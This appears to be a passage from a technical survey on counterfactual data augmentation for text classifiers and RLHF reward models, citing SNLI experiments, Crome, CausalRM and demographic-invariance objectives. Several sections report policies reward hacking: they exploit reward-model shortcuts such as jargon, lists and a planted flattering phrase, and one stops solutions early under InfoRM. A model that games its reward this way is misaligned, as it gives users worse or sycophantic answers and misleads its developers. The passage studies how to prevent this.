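Allowing larger changes can add variety. Howard and colleagues extract the main things a review mentions, such as "movie" and "plot devices", and require a language model to use those words in a new review with the opposite sentiment. The model can change everything else. A classifier trained on these reviews scored about 91.8% on Amazon reviews, compared with 90.0% and 91.0% for classifiers trained on the same number of minimal edits from two automatic methods, and 90.4% for one trained without edits.

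When Howard and colleagues removed the required words and let the edits vary without constraints, performance fell on almost every test, so some similarity to the original seems useful. A larger concern is that only about half of the edits they checked from one version of the method had changed the sentiment. The classifier still improved, but with so many doubtful labels, it is hard to be sure what it learned.

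Current language models can write varied edits cheaply, but someone still has to make sure the labels are right. Sen, Assenmacher and colleagues (2023), in *People Make Better Edits*, compared human edits with those of three automatic editors as training data for detecting sexism and hate speech. When all the edits came from one source, human edits gave the best results on unfamiliar data, and ChatGPT's came close. The other two editors often changed too little to make the opposite label correct, so those edits were mislabeled. For sexism, a mixture of human and automatic edits worked best.

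*iFlip* repeatedly asks a language model to edit a text so that a classifier's prediction flips, giving it feedback after each failed attempt. When language models edited the first sentence of SNLI pairs from a single prompt, they changed BERT's prediction in 17% to 45% of cases, depending on the model and method. With feedback, they succeeded in 44% to 66%. But a changed prediction doesn't prove that the correct label has changed. If BERT treats "no" as a sign of contradiction, the editing model can succeed by adding "no" where it is irrelevant, and the next classifier will learn the same shortcut from the resulting example. Edits used for training therefore need a label check that is independent of the classifier.

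Román Jaimes (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling*, used GPT-5 mini to edit SNLI pairs and kept an edit only if two language models both approved its label. SNLI's best-known shortcuts are in the second sentence of each pair, where "nobody is" always appears with the contradiction label, so the edits changed only the first sentence. The phrase "nobody is" then appeared equally often with contradiction and with agreement.

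Román Jaimes fine-tuned a small version of ELECTRA and counted how often it labelled both members of a pair correctly.

| Training | Ordinary SNLI examples | Both members of a pair correct |
|---|---|---|
| Before training on pairs | 89.4% | 63.5% |
| Pairs only | 84.1% | 81.0% |
| Pairs and an equal number of ordinary examples, newly sampled in each round | 88.4% | 81.0% |

Mixing in ordinary examples preserved almost all the original accuracy without reducing the benefit. But the test pairs came from the same editing process as the training pairs, so the gain may partly come from the model learning patterns specific to GPT-5 mini's edits. One of the two judges was also GPT-5 mini. A test on sentences from another source would show whether the edited first sentences introduced new shortcuts.

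### Training on both versions together

Ordinary training treats an original and its edited copy as two separate examples, but other methods make use of the pairing. An earlier approach by Teney and colleagues computes the direction in which a small change to the text would most change the model's output, and rewards the model when this matches the direction from the original to the copy. This teaches the model which change matters, but not what else might matter.

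Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *PairCFR*, add a contrastive loss, which makes a model's internal representations similar for texts with the same label and different for texts with different labels. For a text x and another text p with the same label, the loss is

−log [exp(s(x, p)/τ) / (exp(s(x, p)/τ) + Σₙ exp(s(x, n)/τ))],

where s measures similarity, τ controls how strongly differences in similarity count, and n runs over the texts in the same training batch that have a different label. These include x's own edited copy, which differs from x only in the edited words. The others differ in many ways, so the model can also use core features that no editor has changed.

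They trained RoBERTa on the edited SNLI data and tested it on five unfamiliar sets of sentence pairs, including the negation stress test. The comparison in the second row of the table adds paraphrases instead of label-flipping edits, made by translating sentences into another language and back.

| Training data and method | Average on five tests | Negation test |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary examples | 64.7% | 52.5% |
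| Ordinary examples and paraphrases, contrastive loss | 65.9% | 56.9% |
| Edits, shuffled among the other examples | 63.8% | 45.8% |
| Edits, in the same batch as their originals | 66.0% | 54.4% |
| Edits, in the same batch, contrastive loss | 66.8% | 55.2% |

The contrastive method reversed the decline on the negation test and gave the best average. With RoBERTa, most of the improvement came from keeping each edit in the same batch as its original, although this step alone made another model, T5, slightly worse. Training without edits came within a point of the best average and did better on negation. For RoBERTa on this task, much of the benefit therefore comes from the training method rather than the edits.

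The third row shows that edited SNLI data make RoBERTa worse on the negation test, as Huang and colleagues and Joshi and He had already found. All three groups used the edits collected by Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton, so their agreement confirms how models respond to that dataset but doesn't show how often other editors would create the same shortcut. Qiu and colleagues found almost no difference between edited and ordinary data on MNLI itself, which suggests that the earlier 3.8-point loss for RoBERTa is at the high end.

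### Larger models

BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA are much smaller than today's language models, so the size of these effects may not carry over. A larger model is more likely to treat "and false is not true" as adding nothing to a sentence, even before fine-tuning, and it may need only a few examples to learn a task. But a correlation between "not" and contradiction is in the training data, so fine-tuning reinforces its use in a model of any size whenever the model is uncertain of the answer.

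*Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) gives some related evidence from larger models that process both images and text. Fine-tuning them on examples of many different shortcuts improved their accuracy on shortcuts they had not seen, but lowered it on ordinary examples. Adding ordinary examples to the training set reduced this drop, as it did for Román Jaimes's much smaller model. For reward models, *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) warns that changing a relevant quality of an answer may unintentionally change spurious attributes too, and adds pairs labelled as ties to counteract this.

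## Counterfactual pairs in reward models and reinforcement learning

A classifier's shortcut fails when its data change. A reward model's data change because developers then use its scores to train a language model, which learns to write whatever scores highest, including answers unlike any that human raters saw.

### How preferences become scores

Raters see a prompt, q, with two answers, a₁ and a₂, and choose the one they prefer. A prompt and an answer together form the input X, and the rater's choice is the label Y. The reward model gives each answer a score, r(q, a), and the Bradley-Terry formula turns the difference between two scores into a probability:

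P(a₁ preferred to a₂) = σ(r(q, a₁) − r(q, a₂)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

A lead of one point corresponds to a 73% chance of winning, and a lead of two points to 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' choices as probable as possible. It doesn't distinguish an answer that won because it was accurate from one that won because it looked thorough.

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) looked for the source of such shortcuts in Skywork, a collection of preference data used to train many open reward models. In a sample of 2,500 pairs, when only one answer contained a list, raters chose it 65.5% of the time. When only one contained jargon, they chose it 54.4% of the time.

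Reinforcement learning can greatly magnify a small preference like this. The language model in training, known as the policy, usually maximises

average reward − β × (divergence from the original model).

The policy that does this best multiplies the original probability of each answer by e^(r/β) and rescales the results to add up to 1. If the answers differed only in jargon, a 54.4% preference for jargon would correspond to a score gap of ln(0.544/0.456), or about 0.18. With β = 0.05, a policy that started out equally likely to write either version would end up writing the jargon version 34 times as often as the plain one.

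Bharadwaj and colleagues tested four reward models trained on Skywork. They used pairs of answers that differed mainly in length, lists, jargon, agreement with the user or vagueness, and made the pairs by rewriting each answer twice, as in RATE. On average, the models disagreed with the majority of human raters on 39.4% of pairs. The researchers then augmented the training data. Where neither answer in a training pair had a given feature, they used GPT-4o to add it to the losing answer and kept the original preference label. Average disagreement fell to 32.5%, with the largest improvements for vagueness and jargon, but disagreement rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for agreement with the user.

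They attribute both increases to overcorrection. The models had favoured lists about as much as people did, so lists were relevant to the right answer. The design also makes overcorrection likely, because the added feature always appears in the losing answer, which teaches a model to penalise lists. Teaching it to ignore them requires pairs labelled as ties.

### Qualities that occur together, and raters who differ

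A reward model can have trouble telling apart even qualities that should raise a score. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, set out causal assumptions under which a reward model can predict preferences between answers nobody has rated. One is that every combination of the relevant qualities occurs in the training data. To test what happens as some combinations become rare, they used an artificial reward that was one quarter truthfulness and three quarters instruction-following. They varied the correlation between the two qualities in training, then tested the models on data with the same correlation and on data with a negative correlation.

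| Correlation in training | 0 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, same correlation | 69.3% | 68.3% | 67.8% | 67.6% |
| Accuracy, negative correlation | 64.5% | 62.0% | 59.7% | 57.8% |

In the full dataset, the correlation was 0.63. Edited answers could supply the rare combinations, such as a truthful answer that ignores the instructions.

Another assumption is that the people who judge one kind of answer have the same preferences as those who judge another. This assumption fails when users rate answers to their own prompts. Medical experts ask about niche topics and like technical detail, so a reward model may learn that anyone who asks about a niche topic wants jargon. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar simulated users who cared about either helpfulness or harmlessness. When each group judged only its own kind of prompt, three model designs all scored below 55% at predicting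 that group's judgements on the other kind. Editing the answers does not solve this problem, because the same people still judge the same prompts.

### Crome, step by step

*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* presents Crome, a method that varies the relevant qualities one at a time and also adds ties:

1. A language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, names five attributes that should determine the quality of an answer, such as accuracy and relevance.
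2. It rewrites answers along one attribute at a time, improving an answer that lost or worsening one that won. The better version is labelled as preferred.
3. Crome pairs two answers to the same question, original or rewritten, with an unrelated question and labels them a tie.
4. A reward model trained only on the original data checks the new pairs. Crome keeps those for which this model's probability is more than 0.2 away from the label, which is 1, 0 or, for ties, 0.5.
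5. The final reward model trains on the original pairs and the new ones that passed, about 3.5 times as many as before.

If d is the difference between two tied answers' scores, the loss for a tie should be −½[log σ(d) + log σ(−d)], which is smallest when d = 0. (The formula as printed has an extra minus sign, which would reward large differences.)

The unrelated question counteracts side effects of the rewriting, such as making the clearer answer longer. If we present a clear answer and a muddled answer about exercise as replies to a question about changing a tyre, both are useless, and the longer one should not score higher.

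The table compares Crome with ordinary training and with RRM, an earlier method that adds answers from other questions. All three models are versions of Gemma-2-9B that take both answers as input together. RewardBench is a standard test for reward models, and reWordBench alters its examples in ways meant to preserve their meaning, such as paraphrasing or adding spaces around punctuation.

| Accuracy (%) | Ordinary | RRM | Crome |
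|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench, average | 81.2 | 82.5 | 87.8 |
| RewardBench, safety | 77.5 | 74.7 | 87.1 |
| RewardBench, reasoning | 85.9 | 87.3 | 94.4 |
| reWordBench | 60.0 | 64.7 | 72.7 |
| New pairs from the training source | 74.6 | 75.2 | 74.0 |

Crome did no better on familiar data, so its advantage is in generalisation. With Bradley-Terry models, which score each answer separately, its lead over RRM on RewardBench shrank to 2 points, and it did worse than RRM on difficult chat questions.

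In the ablations, adding any kind of tie improved on using rewritten pairs alone. Ties using unrelated questions gave the best RewardBench average. The best reWordBench results came from ties in which the language model rewrites the losing answer to have the winner's content but keep its own style.

The coverage assumption may explain why. Ties on unrelated questions constrain a model's scores only for off-topic answers. A score equal to relevance × (quality + a bonus for length) satisfies all of these ties because relevance is zero, but it still rewards length in every on-topic answer. The paper says these ties teach a model to reward bullet points only if the content is relevant. Ties between two answers to the right question cover the missing on-topic cases, but they depend on the rewrite matching the original content exactly, which the paper says it often fails to do.

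### What rests on the language model

Like label-flipping edits, Crome does not require anyone to list the spurious attributes. It does need a list of the relevant attributes, which the language model supplies. If the list omits a quality, no rewritten pair trains the reward model to value it. If the list includes "thoroughness" and the language model makes answers thorough by making them long, the pairs train the reward model to favor length, a shortcut the method was meant to remove.

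A second assumption is that each rewrite changes only one attribute. The paper's theorem assumes perfect edits and spurious attributes that do not change when relevant ones do. Under those conditions, the number of edited pairs required grows only with the logarithm of the number of attributes, so going from 100 spurious attributes to 10,000 would roughly double it. But according to an appendix, some spurious attributes do get "dragged along", so the theorem describes an easier problem than the one the method has to solve.

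Traces left by the rewriting program are less of a concern here than in the earlier example of curly quotation marks. Gemini's rewrite is the winner when it improves an answer and the loser when it worsens one, so Gemini's style does not predict the label as long as the filter keeps similar numbers of each.

In one experiment, a weaker language model, Gemma-3-27B, named the attributes and wrote the edits, and Crome's lead over RRM fell from 5.3 to 2.6 points on RewardBench and from 8.0 to 3.2 on reWordBench. The paper takes the remaining lead as a sign that the strength lies in the causal method. That is reasonable, but at least half of the original lead depended on using a stronger model.

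### Two methods that need no pairs

Some attributes are very hard to edit. It is unclear, for example, what a 100-word answer would have been with 50 words. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses the MMD penalty instead of edited pairs. It sorts answers into bins by length, or by another named attribute, and penalises differences between the bins' reward distributions. It tries both the marginal penalty and the conditional one, which here compares the bins separately within chosen answers and within rejected answers. As with classifiers, neither penalty guarantees counterfactual invariance.

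To test the method on sycophancy, they planted the phrase "Yes, you are right." in the chosen answer of 80% of training pairs and in the rejected answer of the rest. After reinforcement learning with an ordinary reward model, the policy used the phrase in all 50 sampled answers for 92.7% of test prompts. The figure was 62.6% with the marginal penalty and 19.8% with the conditional one. Veitch and colleagues' theory also favours the conditional penalty here, because the label determined where the phrase went. The experiment shows that the penalty can reduce the use of a planted phrase. But the user's tentative answer in the prompt template was always correct, so the phrase was true, and the experiment did not test whether the policy would contradict a user who is wrong.

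On other tasks, it was harder to predict which penalty would work better. Wang and colleagues also trained models to classify reviews in datasets where every positive review mentioned a certain concept, such as food. On Yelp reviews that mentioned one of the concepts studied, the conditional penalty raised average accuracy from 70% to 99%. On IMDb, the conditional penalty lowered accuracy from 74% to 58%, while the marginal penalty raised it to 88%.

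The penalty still requires someone to name the attribute. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) try to avoid this requirement in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*. Their method, CausalRM, splits the model's internal representation of an answer into a "causal" part of 128 numbers and a "non-causal" part of 512. Only the causal part determines the score. A second predictor guesses the rater's choice from the non-causal part, and training changes that part to make the guess fail. Further loss terms limit how much information each part carries and require the two together to reproduce the original representation.

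They also added the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" to 80% of chosen answers and 20% of rejected ones in the training data. On test answers with the phrase added at random, an ordinary reward model trained on this data was 11.4 points less accurate than the same model trained on clean data. CausalRM's accuracy was only 1.7 points lower.

It isn't clear why the method works. The phrase appears only in the chosen answer in 64% of training pairs and only in the rejected answer in 4%. A rule that picks the answer with the phrase, and guesses when both or neither have it, is therefore right 80% of the time. No reward model in the study averaged more than 73% accuracy on the clean version of this data. CausalRM sorts features by whether they predict the label, so by its own objective the phrase belongs in the causal part. The ablations suggest that compression matters most. Accuracy on the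 planted test fell from 70.6% to 46.0% without the limits on information, but only to 67.3% without the second predictor. Compression may happen to discard a shortcut, but nothing in the method ensures that it won't discard a core feature instead.

### Pairs of prompts that differ in race or gender

Counterfactual pairs can also be used in reinforcement learning itself. In *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026) built 2,582 pairs of prompts that differ only in whether a person is Black or White, or female or male. A language model labelled each pair, following a policy the researchers had developed with domain experts.

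| Label | Pairs | What the two answers should do | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invariant | 1,737 | Give the same advice in the same tone | Cooking instructions |
| Dependent | 379 | Differ where the attribute matters | Notable female or male filmmakers |
| Agnostic | 466 | Either is acceptable | Advice before a blind date |

This labelling makes the irrelevance assumption explicit for each pair, instead of applying it to a whole dataset. The researchers acknowledge that the labels involve debatable judgements.

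They started with a small model, Qwen3-4B, fine-tuned on 10,000 prompts that did not mention people. It treated the groups similarly but was not very helpful. They then trained it on invariant pairs with GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method. For each prompt, the model writes 16 answers and becomes more likely to give those that score above the average of the 16. The training made the answers more helpful but widened the differences between groups. Of the five training methods they compared, ordinary GRPO had the largest gap on DiscrimEval, a test of yes-or-no decisions about people, and the lowest accuracy on questions that call for equal treatment.

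The reward model contributed to this. When Demir and colleagues scored identical answers under both prompts of a pair, the score was on average 0.24 points higher under the White or male prompt. That constant difference does not affect GRPO, which compares answers only within one prompt. But answers also earned a bonus of about 0.09 points in race pairs and 0.15 in gender pairs under the prompt they were written for. The policy can therefore gain reward by tailoring its answers to the race or gender indicated in the prompt.

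### Why scores under two prompts are not comparable

Preference data cannot determine how scores under different prompts compare, because the Bradley-Terry formula contains only differences between the scores of answers to the same prompt. If we add 10 points to every score under one prompt, all the predicted preferences stay the same. If the remedy is to require equal average scores for the two prompts, a model can therefore meet the requirement with such a shift, without changing any preference it predicts.

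Suppose the reward model adds 0.6 points to every score under the male prompt, and the average scores are as follows.

| | Scored under the female prompt | Scored under the male prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Answers written for the female prompt | 5.2 | 5.6 |
| Answers written for the male prompt | 5.0 | 5.8 |

If we score each set of answers under its own prompt, we get 5.2 and 5.8, a gap of 0.6 that comes entirely from the arbitrary addition. If we compare the two sets under the same prompt, the addition cancels, and each set leads by 0.2 under its own prompt, which is the tailoring we wanted to detect. Before scoring an answer under the other prompt, Demir and colleagues use fixed rules to swap words such as "she" and "he".

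They compared four training objectives, each added to GRPO.

| Objective | What it does | Typical remaining fault |
|---|---|---|
| Response Matching | Penalises differences in next-word probabilities between the two prompts | Short demographic phrases, after which the answers drift apart |
| Reward Symmetrization | Averages each answer's scores under the two prompts | Whole paragraphs of unrequested demographic commentary |
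| Reward Expectation Matching | Equalises average scores, each set under its own prompt | Remarks about identity or diversity for one group, and changed advice |
| Transformed Reward Expectation Matching | Equalises average scores, both sets under the same prompt | Mostly unrequested commentary or disclaimers |

All four objectives gave about the same helpfulness reward as ordinary GRPO on new prompts. Three language models that judged the answers rated the last objective highest. Response Matching did well on multiple-choice tests but much worse in open-ended answers. When asked about the role of a "female change management executive", a model trained with Response Matching included championing gender inclusion, which it did not mention for a male executive.

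Every objective slowed the growth of bias, but none restored the starting model's invariance. One reason may be that two answers can have equal scores and still give different advice. Doubling the weight on the last objective narrowed the DiscrimEval gap but lowered the helpfulness reward and the judges' marks.

Results were mixed when training also included dependent pairs and prompts that did not mention people. According to the judges, the models still used demographic information where it mattered. But the DiscrimEval gap reached the same level as with ordinary GRPO, and training with the last objective produced fewer correct answers than ordinary GRPO on questions that call for different treatment. The judges' marks are also noisy. Each judge saw one answer at a time and had to imagine the other, and agreement between judges was only fair (0.26 to 0.39, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance).

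### What optimisation adds

The pairs constrain a reward model only on the attributes they vary, while a policy can change anything about its answers. How much the policy exploits errors in the other attributes depends on how strongly it is optimized against the reward model. The paper on Crome tests its reward models by best-of-N selection, in which a language model writes up to 32 answers and the reward model picks one. No answer can become more than 32 times as likely as before. Reinforcement learning has no such limit. With a KL penalty of β = 0.05, an undeserved bonus of one point would multiply an answer's odds by e²⁰, or almost 500 million, if training reached the optimum.

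Even best-of-N selection can make answers worse. With an ordinary reward model, the share of requests in one set of harmful requests that received a harmful answer rose from 32.8% to 42.1% as N increased from 2 to 32. With Crome, it rose from 32.2% to 39.4%. Crome slowed the increase, much as Demir and colleagues' objectives slowed the growth of bias.

In the CausalRM experiments, a policy exploited a flaw that had barely shown up in ordinary tests. InfoRM, an earlier method based on compression, ranked pairs of mathematics solutions correctly 66.1% of the time, close to the 67.9% of an ordinary reward model. The policy gave the right final answer to 66.9% of problems before reinforcement learning, 67.8% after training with the ordinary reward model, and 48.0% after training with InfoRM. The policy trained with InfoRM had learned to write solutions that often stopped before the final answer.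 Pairs of finished solutions probably contain little evidence about how to score unfinished ones.

A policy can also satisfy a counterfactual objective in an unintended way. The demographic commentary under Reward Symmetrization may be an example. Demir and colleagues suspect that this commentary scored well under both prompts, in which case averaging the two scores would not discourage it.

Unlike a fixed set of pairs, their objectives adapt as the policy's behavior changes, because they compare its current answers at every step. A developer who relies on fixed pairs, as in Crome, would have to inspect the policy's new answers, find which features it has begun to exploit and add pairs that vary those features. For preference data in general, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar similarly recommend that developers deliberately vary the attributes whose effect on preferences is uncertain, instead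 of collecting whatever comparisons users happen to provide.
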